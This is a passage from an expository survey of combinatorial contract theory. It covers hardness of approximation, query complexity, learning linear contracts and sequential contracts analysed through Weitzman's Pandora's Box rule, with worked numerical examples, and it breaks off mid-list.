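*On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2023) proved that for submodular rewards, no polynomial-time algorithm using value queries can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, however small, unless P = NP.

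The proof uses coverage functions, in which the reward is the total weight of the elements that the agent's actions cover at least once. For example, if the actions are software tests and the elements are lines of code, a second test that runs the same lines as the first adds nothing to the reward.

In the proof, all elements have equal weight and each action covers a fraction 1/k of them. The puzzle comes with a promise that either some k actions cover everything without overlapping, or the actions overlap so much that no selection does noticeably better than a random one. In the overlapping case, bk actions cover at most a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵇ of the elements, plus a tiny error, for every b up to a fixed limit. For example, k actions cover at most about 63% of the elements and 2k actions at most about 86%. Ezra and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell which of the two cases holds. Feige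 had proved this in 1998 with a bound only for selections of exactly k actions, but the contract problem needs bounds for other numbers too, because a contract does not fix how many actions the agent takes.

To turn the puzzle into a contract, suppose success is worth $1 million to the principal. The k non-overlapping actions, if they exist, together give a success probability of ½. Each action costs 99.99% of the reward it brings by itself. Ezra and colleagues then add one expensive action, which raises the probability of success by ½ whatever else the agent does and costs 99.9999% of the reward it brings. The agent does nothing if its share of the reward is below 0.9999, and takes the expensive action only if its share is at least 0.999999.

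| | Principal's expected gain from the best share below 0.999999 | Principal's expected gain from the best share of 0.999999 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Some k actions cover everything | At least $50 | At most $1 |
| The actions overlap | Less than 6 cents | At least 50 cents |

When the actions overlap, the agent takes very few of them at any share below 0.999999, because each additional one soon adds less than it costs. The principal then earns more by paying for the expensive action. Any contract that earns at least 12% of the optimum must therefore have a share below 0.999999 if k actions cover everything, and a share of 0.999999 or more if they overlap, so an algorithm that always found such a contract would solve the puzzle. Moving the costs even closer to the rewards extends this argument to smaller percentages.

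Without the expensive action, knowing a nearly optimal share would not be enough to find the answer. To work out what that share earns, the principal would still have to compute the agent's best response, which is also hard.

The theorem holds even if the algorithm receives a compact description of the whole reward function, so the difficulty is computational, not a lack of information. But the principal in this example can hope to earn only about $50 from a million-dollar project, and the proof does not rule out good approximations for projects whose costs are well below their rewards.

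Ezra and colleagues proved a stronger limit for XOS functions, a class that includes all submodular functions. An XOS function is the maximum of several additive functions. Each additive function assigns every action a fixed value, and the reward is the highest total that any of them gives for the agent's actions. Suppose one additive function assigns 0.3 each to actions 1 and 2 and nothing to action 3, while another assigns 0.4 to action 3 and nothing to the others. The resulting XOS function is not submodular, because action 2 adds nothing to action 3 alone but adds 0.2 to actions 1 and 3 together, where the first additive function now gives the highest total, 0.6.

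For XOS rewards and any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm using value queries can guarantee a fraction n^(−1/2+ε) of the optimum, unless P = NP. With n = 10,000 actions, n^(−1/2) is 1/100. The proof starts from the problem of finding a network's largest clique, the largest group of nodes that are all linked to one another. Håstad and Zuckerman had shown that even roughly estimating its size is NP-hard.

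Each node becomes an action, and the proof adds a clique of d new nodes. The agent earns a bonus for choosing a clique, and a further bonus on the first d nodes. For a supposed algorithm with approximation ratio β, Ezra and colleagues set the numbers so that only two shares are worth considering:

- At the lower share, the agent picks a clique of d nodes, and the principal expects 2d/β.
- At the higher share, the agent picks the largest clique, and the principal expects roughly the number of nodes in it.

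If the original network has no clique larger than d, the algorithm must return the lower share. If it has a clique of at least 2d/β² nodes, the algorithm must return the higher share. Running the algorithm with d = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on therefore estimates the size of the largest clique to within a factor of β²/4. Since no fast algorithm can estimate that size to within a factor much better than 1/n, β cannot be much larger than 1/√n.

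This bound does not carry over to submodular rewards, because the reward function in the proof does not have diminishing returns. Adding an unlinked node to a clique loses the clique bonus, but adding another node after that loses nothing. For submodular rewards, Ezra and colleagues ruled out only guarantees of a constant fraction. Feldman lists the best achievable guarantee with value queries as an open problem for both classes.

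### When the principal can ask for best responses

The subset-sum proof relies on the agent's best response being hard to compute. Dütting and colleagues therefore asked in 2021 whether the problem becomes easy if the principal can make demand queries, which reveal the best response at any share. *The Query Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) proves that with submodular rewards, finding the exact optimum can still take exponentially many demand queries.

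They built a reward function with two properties. One is equal revenue, meaning that every set of actions is the best response at some share, and all these shares earn the principal the same amount. The actions cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so every set has a different total cost. The rounded figures for two actions are as follows.

| Agent's set | Cost | Expected reward | Lowest share at which the agent picks it | Principal's expected gain |
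|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 2.618 | 0.618 | 1 |
| {2} | 2 | 3.956 | 0.747 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 5.195 | 0.807 | 1 |

(Here the project brings in 1 even when the agent does nothing. As before, dividing all rewards and costs by a constant turns the rewards into probabilities.)

Now suppose one non-empty set, chosen at random, brings a tiny bonus. The share that induces this set becomes the only optimal one. A value query helps only if it is about this set, because the bonus doesn't change the answers for other sets. Finding the set takes at least 2ⁿ⁻² value queries on average, or over 280 trillion for 50 actions.

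The other property is sparse demand, which means that at any list of prices, only a few sets are so close to the best that a tiny bonus could make them the best. Because returns diminish, an action that is nearly worth its price alongside an expensive set is clearly worth it alongside a much cheaper one. So each action's value is close to its price for only a limited range of sets. By counting these ranges, Dütting and colleagues showed that with n actions, at most 2(n + 1)(n + 2) sets are this close to the best at any prices, or 5,304 sets for 50 actions.

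Without knowing where the bonus is, the principal can work out which sets could be the answer to a demand query, then find the answer by making a value query for each of them. At most 5,304 value queries can therefore replace one demand query here, and finding the bonus still takes more than 50 billion demand queries on average. This result holds however much computing power the principal has and does not depend on P ≠ NP.

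Demand queries help a great deal in other cases. Dütting and colleagues also constructed a family of submodular reward functions in which any half of the actions normally brings slightly less than any larger set, but one particular half may bring almost as much. Only two shares can be optimal, and two demand queries are enough to choose between them. An algorithm limited to value queries would have to search through the possible halves, whose number grows exponentially with the number of actions.

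### Getting within a chosen percentage

In the equal-revenue example, the principal loses almost nothing by missing the bonus, because the principal earns nearly as much at every other critical value. With demand queries, the principal can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum if the reward function is monotone, meaning that extra actions never lower the reward.

The method works because giving the agent a higher share never lowers the expected reward. Suppose the best contract leaves the principal 10% of the reward. A contract that leaves between 9.9% and 10% gives the agent a slightly higher share, so the expected reward is at least as large and the principal earns at least 99% of the optimum. The principal can therefore try keeping 99% of the reward, then 99% of that, and so on, and choose the best contract found.

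It is hard to know when to stop, because the best share may be extremely close to 1. If the principal's optimal portion is a millionth of the reward, a grid of evenly spaced shares will miss it, and the shrinking steps will take a long time to reach it. The 2021 paper by Dütting and colleagues sets the stopping point by the precision of the numbers. If all rewards and costs have k binary digits, the optimal portion is at least 2⁻ᵏ, and about 69 × k shares are enough to get within 1% of the optimum. The number of queries then depends on how many digits the rewards and costs have.

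*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) removes this dependence for additive costs. At a share of 1, the agent's gain is f(S) − c(S), so a single demand query finds the largest possible welfare. Treating each set as one action in the standard model shows that this welfare is at most 2ⁿ times what the principal can earn from the best contract. The algorithm also guesses one action in the optimal set and uses its cost to estimate the scale of the problem. Together, the bound and the estimate limit how small the principal's optimal portion can be. Shrinking the portion by a factor of 1 − ε at each step covers a 2ⁿ-fold range in a number of steps proportional to n/ε. With n possible guesses, the algorithm needs on the order of n²/ε value and demand queries to find a contract that earns at least 1 − ε times the optimum.

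This is an FPTAS if each query counts as one step. A principal who can find out how the agent would respond to a given share therefore needs to do so for relatively few shares. This is consistent with the results of Ezra and colleagues, because answering even one demand query can itself be NP-hard for submodular rewards.

### Costs that interact

The guess about one action's cost works when costs are additive. Feldman notes that it also works when they are subadditive, meaning that doing two sets of actions together costs no more than doing them separately. But an agent who is already busy may find each further task more costly than the last, and then the cost of one action gives no useful limit on the cost of the whole set.

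In September 2026, Deng, Li and Liu solved this problem in *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* by using the reward from one action instead of its cost. Their theorem allows any non-negative cost for each set, as long as doing nothing is free. The reward function must be monotone and also subadditive, which means that two sets of actions together bring no more than the sum of what they bring separately. All submodular and XOS functions are subadditive. The algorithm uses on the order of n log(n + 1)/ε best-response and value queries to find a contract that earns at least 1 − ε times the optimum.

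The proof has three steps:

1. The largest possible welfare is at most n times the principal's best gain. As the share rises from 0 to 1, the agent's best gain grows from zero to the largest possible welfare. The proof assigns this growth to the points at which new actions first enter the agent's set. There are at most n such points, and the growth assigned to each is no more than the principal could earn there.
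2. Of the actions in the optimal set, the one with the largest reward by itself brings at least 1/n of the whole set's reward.
3. If the principal knew which action that was, these two facts would place the optimal portion within a range whose top is at most n² times its bottom. The algorithm tries every action in turn and searches each range in shrinking steps.

With 30 actions and an error of 1%, each range takes about 680 steps, so the search tries about 20,000 shares in all.

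When rewards are additive, supply queries can replace the best-response queries. A supply query takes a payment for each action and returns the set with the highest total payment minus cost. Finding the exact optimum can take exponentially many supply queries, even if the costs are supermodular. Approximating the optimum is this hard only at extreme precision. Deng and colleagues showed that the number of queries is also exponential if the permitted error shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ.

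They also allowed the agent's choice to fall short of the best one by up to τ. The principal then still earns at least (1 − ε) times the optimum, minus 3τ/ε. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, the extra loss is at most 0.03, which is small if the principal expects to earn 0.5 but makes the guarantee worthless if she expects only 0.02.

The theorem excludes complementary actions, such as data cleaning and model training in the consultancy example, which together bring far more than the sum of their separate rewards. The 2024 algorithm handles such rewards when costs are additive.

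### Learning a share from past agents

So far the principal could query the rewards and the agent's responses. A principal who does not know a new agent's costs may still have information about similar agents. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025), the principal sees the types of agents drawn at random from a population and chooses one contract for the next agent from that population. An agent's type consists of the costs and rewards of all its actions. The paper studies how many sampled agents the principal must see to choose a good contract.

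A share can overfit, meaning that it does well on the sample by coincidence. The risk depends on how flexible the available contracts are, which pseudo-dimension measures. Given m agents and a target for the principal's gain from each, every share produces a pattern of targets met and missed. The pseudo-dimension is the largest m for which, with some choice of agents and targets, varying the share produces all 2ᵐ possible patterns.

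For linear contracts, the pseudo-dimension is of order log N, where N is the largest number of critical values an agent can have. Between two critical values, the principal's gain from an agent changes linearly with the share, so it crosses that agent's target at most once. With m agents, the pattern of which gains meet their targets can therefore change only about 2mN times as the share rises from 0 to 1. All 2ᵐ patterns can occur only if 2ᵐ is at most roughly 2mN, which limits m to the order of log N.

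The number of examples needed for a nearly optimal share grows polynomially in log N. With 30 actions and gross-substitutes rewards, N is at most 465, and its base-2 logarithm is about 9. With submodular rewards, N can exceed a billion, but the logarithm is still only 30. So a principal who does not know the agent's costs can learn a good share from a moderate number of past agents, even when the critical values are far too many to list. However, the share that does best on the sample may still be hard to compute.

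The principal also needs to know past agents' costs, which are often as hidden as their actions. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who, in each of T rounds, offers a contract to an agent of unknown type and sees only the outcome. The paper measures success by regret, the total shortfall compared with offering the best fixed contract in every round.

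For linear contracts, the lowest achievable regret grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, however many actions the agent has, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/3). A simple calculation gives the same rate. If the principal tries K evenly spaced shares, one of them is at most 1/K above the best share. A higher share never lowers the reward, so using that one loses at most 1/K per round. Trying each share about T/K times leaves a statistical error of about √(K/T). The two losses balance when K is about T^(1/3), or 100 shares for a million rounds.

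Here the agents work out their own best responses, so the principal does not have to compute them. But learning is slow, since halving the average shortfall takes about eight times as many rounds. The guarantee also limits the absolute loss, not the loss as a percentage of the optimum. An average loss of 0.01 per round matters little if the best share earns 0.4, but in the coverage example the best contract earned only about $50 from a project worth $1 million, which is 0.00005 on the same scale.

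General contracts are much harder to learn. Zhu and colleagues proved that with m possible outcomes, regret over T rounds can grow at least as fast as T^(1 − 1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes, halving the average regret per round could take 4,096 times as many rounds. The proof relies on cases where the agent's number of actions is exponential in m, so learning may be faster when the agent has only a few actions.

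## The agent tries actions one at a time

An agent who must choose a set of actions in advance pays for all of them, even when the first would have been enough. In *Sequential Contracts*, Ezra and colleagues let the agent take one action, pay its cost and see the result before deciding whether to stop or take another. When the agent stops, they hand over one of the results obtained so far. The principal collects the reward for that result and pays the agent the amount the contract sets for it.

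The recruiter in the earlier example bears the cost of every interview, but the employer sees only the final candidate, not how many others the recruiter met.

Costs and probabilities work as in the standard model, and result j is again worth r_j to the principal. The agent can take each of the n actions once. This section covers the version in which the actions are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the other actions from the result of one. An agent who takes no action delivers no result and receives no payment.

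A strategy is a plan for every possible series of results. If a strategy has an expected reward of R and an expected total cost of C, then at a share of α the agent expects αR − C and the principal expects (1 − α)R. These are the same formulas as for sets of actions, except that C now depends on how early the agent expects to stop. As before, the agent's expected payoff from each strategy is a straight line in α, and the best share for the principal is zero or a critical value.

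The agent has too many strategies to compare one by one, so the principal needs another way to find the agent's best one. Economists developed such a method decades earlier for a problem about search.

### Pandora's Box

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces n closed boxes. Each box holds a prize whose size she doesn't know, though she knows its probability distribution. She pays a fee for each box she opens, may stop at any time, and keeps only the largest prize she has found.

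The agent faces the same problem. The actions are the boxes and their costs are the fees. The prize in a box is the payment for the action's result, so the principal sets the size of the prizes through the contract.

In Weitzman's main example, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise saves nothing. The department should start with omega, even though alpha costs less, saves more on average (77.5 against 48) and always saves something.

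Weitzman's version includes development times and an interest rate. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a survey by Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), leaves these out, which makes the reason easier to see. If the department starts with alpha, it will want to develop omega as well, whatever alpha saves. Even if alpha saves 100, omega offers a 20% chance of gaining another 140, which is worth 28 on average and costs 20. The department therefore always pays for both technologies, and its expected gain is 75. If it starts with omega, it has a 20% chance of finding the saving of 240, in which case it can skip alpha and save the 15 that alpha costs. This raises the expected gain to 78.

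Weitzman's solution gives each box a single number, its reservation value. Suppose the agent already holds a result that pays z for certain, and is considering one more action, whose payment T is uncertain. If T turns out higher than z, the agent gains T − z. Otherwise the agent keeps z. The reservation value is the z at which the average improvement exactly covers the cost of the action:

E[(T − z)⁺] = c.

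Here E stands for the average, and (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent gains by trying the action exactly when it has less than z in hand. An action that costs nothing has an infinite reservation value. Alpha's reservation value is 70, because 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15, and omega's is 140, because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20.

Weitzman proved that the agent does best by trying actions in order from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and stopping once the best payment in hand exceeds the next reservation value. If the two are equal, the agent can do either. (One passage in the first version of *Sequential Contracts* misprints this order.)

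With this rule, the agent doesn't have to compare every possible strategy. It can choose the order of actions before seeing any results, and only the decision to stop depends on those results. It can also calculate each action's reservation value without considering the other actions. In the set-based model with submodular rewards, by contrast, finding the agent's best response can be NP-hard.

The size of any payment below the reservation value has no effect on it. Alpha's reservation value would still be 70 if its lower saving were 0 or 69 instead of 55. A poor result matters little when the agent is choosing what to try next, because the agent can then try another action. For the same reason, Weitzman's rule favours actions with a small chance of a large payment. Spreading out an action's possible payments without changing their average never lowers its reservation value, and often raises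 it.

### Why the highest reservation value comes first

Weitzman proved the rule by induction on the number of boxes, with several lines of algebra at each step. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a shorter proof that uses an idea from financial options.

Suppose an investor covers the cost of every action the agent tries. In return, when the agent hands over a result whose payment T exceeds the action's reservation value z, the investor takes the part above z. The agent then bears no costs and receives the smaller of T and z, called the capped payment.

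The part of the payment above z averages exactly c, by the definition of z. The investor therefore breaks even on an action if the agent hands over its result whenever that result pays more than z. If the agent sometimes hands over a different result instead, the investor has paid c without collecting the excess, and loses money on average. No strategy lets the investor make a profit on average.

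The investor only exchanges money with the agent, so what the agent would earn alone equals what the agent earns under this arrangement plus the investor's profit or loss. The investor's profit is never positive, and the agent earns the capped payment of one action, which is at most the highest capped payment among all n actions. So no strategy can earn the agent more than the average of that highest capped payment.

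Weitzman's rule reaches this limit, for two reasons:

- **The investor breaks even.** When a result pays more than its own reservation value, it also pays more than every reservation value still to come, because the agent is working downwards. The agent stops and hands it over.
- **The agent ends up with the highest capped payment.** An untried action has a capped payment no higher than its reservation value, which is below both the payment in hand and the reservation value of the action that produced it. An action that the agent tried earlier and moved on from paid less than the reservation values of the actions that followed.

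In the research example, alpha's capped payment is 55 or 70 and omega's is 0 or 140. The larger of the two is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78 on average, which is what the department earns by starting with omega.

The proof uses independence to show that the investor breaks even. The agent decides whether to try an action after seeing earlier results. If those results carry no information about the action, its excess over z averages c when the agent tries it, as it does overall. With correlated actions, the agent could try an action mainly when earlier results make it likely to pay well. The investor would then collect more than c on average, and the limit on the agent's earnings would no longer hold. Weitzman expected that it could also be worthwhile to start with an action whose result is informative about the others, and saw no simple rule that accounted for this.

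### Paying for a second attempt only when the first fails

Suppose a successful project is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent has two independent ways to attempt it. Action A costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Action B costs 0.16 and succeeds with probability 0.4.

At a share of α, the agent receives α for a success. The reservation value z of A solves 0.5 × (α − z) = 0.1, so it is α − 0.2, and the reservation value of B is α − 0.4. The agent therefore prefers to start with A at any share, and is willing to try it once the share reaches 0.2. At a share of 0.4, the agent is also willing to try B if A fails.

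| What the agent does | Share needed | Chance of success | Agent's expected cost | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A, then B if A fails | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| A and B, chosen together in advance | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

In both models, B changes the outcome only when A fails and B succeeds, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An agent who commits in advance always bears B's cost of 0.16, so the share has to be at least 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. An agent who acts step by step tries B only when A has failed, which happens half the time, so the expected cost is 0.08 and a share of 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 is enough.

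The principal therefore gives a step-by-step agent a share of 0.4 and earns 0.42. If the agent had to commit, the principal would settle for A alone and earn 0.40.

When every action either succeeds or fails and all successes are worth 1, an action with cost c and success probability q has a reservation value of α − c/q. The agent ranks the actions by c/q, the cost per unit of success probability. The share α doesn't affect this ranking, only how far down the list the agent goes before giving up. There are at most n critical values, so with four such actions the principal has at most four positive shares to compare, although the agent has over 200,000 strategies.

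In projects of this kind, the principal never loses from letting the agent act step by step. An agent who commits in advance includes an action only if the agent's share times the added chance of success covers the action's cost c. The added chance is at most q, the action's own chance of success, so the share must be at least c/q. At that share, a step-by-step agent would also be willing to try the action if everything before it had failed. The project is therefore at least as likely to succeed with a step-by-step agent as with one who commits in advance, at any given share.

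The gain from trying actions one at a time can be very large. Kleinberg and colleagues show how much searchers can lose by deciding everything at once, using an example with many options that each have a tiny chance of a huge prize. The same idea works for contracts. Suppose there are 10,000 options, each costing 0.9 and yielding 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. If the agent receives a 0.9 share of the reward, a step-by-step agent breaks even on average on each attempt and keeps going until one succeeds. Success is almost certain, and the principal earns about 100.

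An agent who has to choose the number of attempts in advance is much more expensive to motivate. Each extra attempt is a little less useful than the one before, because an earlier one may already have succeeded, so the principal has to offer a larger share to get more attempts. The principal's best offer is a share of about 0.95, which gets around 53 attempts and leaves the principal with about 2.7.

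When there are more than two possible results, however, the principal can earn less from an agent who tries actions one at a time than from one who commits in advance. Suppose A costs 0.1 and B costs 1. Each succeeds with probability 0.5, but a success is worth 6 from A and 10 from B. An agent who has to commit takes both actions at a share of 2/7, and the principal earns about 4.64. At low shares, a step-by-step agent starts with A and stops if A yields 6. The principal's best share is then 0.2, which is just enough for the agent to try B after A fails, and the principal earns 4.4. Getting the agent to start with B requires a share of 0.45, which leaves the principal about 3.6. The principal earns more from the committed agent because that agent takes B even when A yields 6, and B sometimes yields 10.

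### A higher share can change the order

The share can also affect which action the agent tries first. Suppose a designer can adapt an old layout or attempt a new one. Adapting the old layout is the safe action, which costs 1 and yields a result worth 4 for certain. Attempting a new one is the risky action, which costs 2 and yields a result worth 10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing.

When the agent's share is α, the safe action's reservation value is 4α − 1. The risky action's is 10α − 4 if α is at least 0.4. At lower shares it is negative, so the agent would not try the risky action even if earlier actions had produced nothing.

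| Share | Safe action's reservation value | Risky action's reservation value | What the agent does | Expected reward | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | Safe action only | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Safe action only | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Risky action, then safe if it fails | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 2.67 | Risky action, then safe if it fails | 7 | 2.33 |

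At a share of 0.4, the risky action is worth trying for an agent that has not yet secured a payment. But the agent takes the safe action first and then stops, because the payment of 1.6 from that action exceeds the risky action's reservation value of 0.

At a share of 0.5, the reservation values are equal. If the agent takes only the safe action, it earns 2 − 1 = 1. If it starts with the risky action, its expected payment is 3.5 and its expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so it also earns 1. The agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour and starts with the risky action. The principal then earns 3.5, compared with 3 at the lowest share for which the agent takes the safe action.

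The order changes because the share multiplies the rewards but does not change the costs. Raising the share by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the safe action's reservation value and, above a share of 0.4, adds 1 to the risky action's. If the principal offers a low share, the agent may therefore do little work and favor the safe action. If the agent had to commit in advance, the principal would have to offer a share of 2/3 to get both actions, and would do better to offer 0.25 and get only the safe one.

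### Finding the best share

Ezra and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best share exactly for any list of independent actions. It runs in time polynomial in the number of actions n and the number of possible results m, and it tracks how each action's reservation value changes as the share rises from 0 to 1.

At a given share, only results that pay more than z count towards z. Let Q be the total probability of these results and r̄ their average reward. The equation that defines the reservation value then becomes Q(αr̄ − z) = c, which gives

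z = αr̄ − c/Q.

This is a straight line in α as long as the same results count. As α rises, the least valuable results drop out one by one, so r̄ increases and the line gets steeper. The reservation value is therefore a convex curve made of at most m straight pieces. For the risky action, both results count when α is below 0.4, and the curve is 5α − 2. Above 0.4, only the result worth 10 counts, and the curve is 10α − 4.

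The corners of the curve have a simple meaning. With result j in hand, the agent becomes willing to try an action at the share

α = c / E[(X − r_j)⁺],

where X is the uncertain reward from the action. This is the cost divided by the average improvement in the reward. For the risky action, it is 2/5 = 0.4 with nothing in hand and 2/3 with the safe result in hand.

Under Weitzman's rule, the agent orders the actions by their reservation values and decides whether to stop by comparing the next reservation value with αr_j, the payment for the best result so far. The agent's best response can therefore change only at a share α where two reservation-value curves cross, or where one of them crosses a payment line αr_j.

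There are about n²/2 pairs of curves, and each pair can cross on the order of m times. A convex curve also crosses a straight line at most twice, which adds on the order of nm crossings. In total, there are at most on the order of n²m critical values. With 30 actions and five possible results, n²m is 4,500.

The principal can then find the best share in four steps:

1. Work out the straight pieces of each action's reservation-value curve.
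2. List every share at which two curves cross or a curve crosses a payment line, and add zero to the list.
3. At each share on the list, sort the actions by reservation value and calculate the expected reward.
4. Multiply each expected reward by 1 − α and choose the share with the highest answer.

In the example with the safe and risky actions, the list contains 0, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 2/3. The agent's behaviour changes only at 0.25 and 0.5. At 2/3, for instance, the agent would become willing to try the risky action after the safe one, but it already starts with the risky one. The extra entries don't affect the result because the principal calculates the gain at every share on the list.

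Step 3 is quick because only the best result so far affects what the agent does next. The principal goes through the actions in order and tracks m probabilities, one for each result that could be the best so far. At each action, the agent stops if the best result pays more than the action's reservation value, and otherwise tries the action and updates the best result. At a share of 0.5, the risky action produces a reward of 10 half the time, and the agent stops. The other half of the time, it produces nothing, and the agent takes the safe action. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

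*Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best linear contract, in a closely related model where the agent may care about the prizes as well as the payment.

### Settling ties

At the best share, the agent is usually indifferent between two strategies, so the algorithm has to break ties correctly. In the last example, at a share of 0.5, putting the safe action first would give the principal an expected gain of 2 instead of 3.5.

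Comparing all the tied strategies could take too long. Ten actions with the same reservation value allow 3,628,800 different orders, and the agent could also let the order depend on earlier results. Ezra and colleagues avoid the comparison by changing the contract very slightly. If the contract pays t_j for result j, the changed contract pays

t_j + ε(r_j − t_j),

where ε is a tiny positive number. The agent receives the old payment plus a small fraction of what the principal would have kept. Any strategy now earns the agent what it earned before, plus ε times what it earned the principal under the original contract. Of the strategies that used to tie, the agent now strictly prefers the one that is best for the principal. If some still tie, they are equally good for both parties.

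The change must be small enough that no strategy that was worse for the agent becomes the best one. Ezra and colleagues showed that changing each payment by at most δ changes each reservation value by at most δ. A sufficiently small ε therefore preserves every strict comparison between reservation values and payments, and affects only the ties.

For a linear contract, this means a slightly higher share. At a share of 0.501, the safe action's reservation value is 1.004 and the risky action's is 1.01, so the agent starts with the risky one. The principal can work out the agent's strategy at 0.501 and use it to calculate the gain at 0.5.

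Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026), in *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, instead break ties by reducing all costs by the same tiny percentage. If two strategies earn the agent the same αR − C, the one with the higher expected reward R must also have the higher expected cost C. The agent's best response is therefore the tied strategy with the highest expected cost, which the reduction helps the most. In the example, the reduction favors starting with the risky action, which costs 2.5 on average, over taking only the safe action, which costs 1. Reducing the costs affects the agent's choice in the same way as a slightly higher share.

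A principal who does not want to rely on the agent's goodwill can offer 0.501, which lowers the expected gain only from 3.5 to 3.493. Offering too little costs much more. At a share of 0.49, the agent takes only the safe action, and the principal earns 2.04. A principal who is unsure of the agent's costs therefore has good reason to pay a little more than the calculated share.

### Stages, required orders and limited attempts

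The algorithm of Ezra and colleagues covers actions that the agent can take in any order and complete in a single step. Researchers have studied the search problem under other conditions, and reservation values still work under some of them.

In one extension, an action can have several stages, and the agent learns more after each stage and can abandon the action at any point. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that Weitzman's rule still works if the agent calculates a new reservation value at each stage and always continues with the action whose current value is highest. *Matching with Nested and Bundled Pandora Boxes* (Bowers and Waggoner, 2024) gives a direct formula for these values.

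Stages can make a project much cheaper to commission. Suppose a prototype costs 0.05 and looks promising half the time. Completing a promising project costs another 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.8, while an unpromising one always fails. Success is worth 1 to the principal. If the agent receives a 0.375 share, it expects to gain 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.2 = 0.1 from completing a promising project. Since only half of prototypes look promising, its expected gain before building one is 0.05, which just covers the prototype's cost. The project succeeds with probability 0.4, and the principal earns 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25 on average.

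If the agent had to commit to both stages at the start, the cost would be 0.25 for the same 0.4 chance of success. The principal would have to offer a share of 0.625 and would earn only 0.15. The principal gains from the agent's freedom to give up, even though the contract pays only for success and the principal never sees the prototype.

Many projects also have steps that must come in a certain order. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if one particular earlier action unlocks each later action, so that the actions form a tree, a modified reservation value still leads to the best strategy. If any one of several actions can unlock the same later action, finding a strategy that earns even a small fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

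The rule can also fail when the number of attempts is limited. If Weitzman's research department can develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which has an expected gain of 62.5 compared with 28 for omega, even though omega has the higher reservation value. As Weitzman noted, the rule gives the right order once the searcher has decided which boxes to consider, but choosing the boxes is the hard part. An agent with a tight deadline may therefore start with an action other than the one with the highest reservation value.

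The rule can also fail if the agent may hand over a result without checking it first, as when a recruiter puts forward a candidate without an interview. This saves the cost of checking, but the agent has to accept whatever the result turns out to be. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, finding the best strategy is then NP-hard, but for any fixed percentage, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within that percentage of the optimum.

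## Richer payment rules and related outcomes

A linear contract has only one adjustable number, the agent's share of the reward. When the agent tries actions one at a time, this share determines both how long the agent keeps trying and which action comes first, so the best share for one can be wrong for the other. A general contract sets a separate payment for each result, which gives the principal more control but makes the best contract harder to find.

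### Setting each payment separately

In one of the earlier examples, A costs 0.1 and B costs 1. Each succeeds with probability 0.5, and a success is worth 6 from A and 10 from B. The agent is willing to try A if an outcome of 6 pays at least 0.2, and B if an outcome of 10 pays at least 2. The best share, 0.2, pays 2 for an outcome of 10 and 1.2 for an outcome of 6. The payment of 1.2 is six times the minimum needed for A, and it makes the agent start with A.

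| Payment for a 6 | Payment for a 10 | What the agent does | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (a share of 0.2) | 2 | A, then B if A fails | 4.40 |
| 2.7 (a share of 0.45) | 4.5 | B, then A if B fails | 3.58 |
| 0 | 2 | B only | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 2 | B, then A if B fails | 5.45 |

Under the last contract, both reservation values are zero. The agent breaks even whichever action comes first, and starts with B because the principal prefers it. The principal earns 5.45, which is the highest welfare any strategy can produce, so the principal could not earn more under any other contract. A principal who does not want to rely on the agent to break ties in the principal's favor can pay 0.21 and 2.02 instead, and still earn about 5.44.

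The same method works whenever each action either fails or produces a result that no other action can produce, because the principal can then tell from a successful result which action produced it. For each action worth taking, the principal pays the action's cost divided by its chance of success if it succeeds, and captures the whole welfare of the project.

The problem gets harder when different actions can produce the same result. Suppose a third action, C, also yields a 6 with probability 0.5, but costs 0.5. The agent will try C only if a 6 pays at least 1, and the principal cannot pay more for C's 6 than for A's. With a payment of 1 for a 6, the agent starts with A unless a 10 pays at least 2.8. At payments of 1 and 2.8, the agent tries B, then A, then C, and the principal earns 5.475. C adds 0.625 to the project's welfare, but the principal gains only 0.025 because motivating C also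 means paying more for the results of A and B.

### Searching the space of contracts

With m possible results, a contract is a list of m payments, or a point in m-dimensional space. In the example with only A and B, the principal pays nothing for failure, so each contract is a point (t_6, t_10) in a plane, where t_6 and t_10 are the payments for a 6 and a 10. The linear contracts all lie on one line through the origin, and the best contract, (0.2, 2), is not on that line.

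The agent's behaviour can change only where the contract crosses one of these lines:

- **t_6 = 0.2:** an agent with nothing in hand becomes willing to try A.
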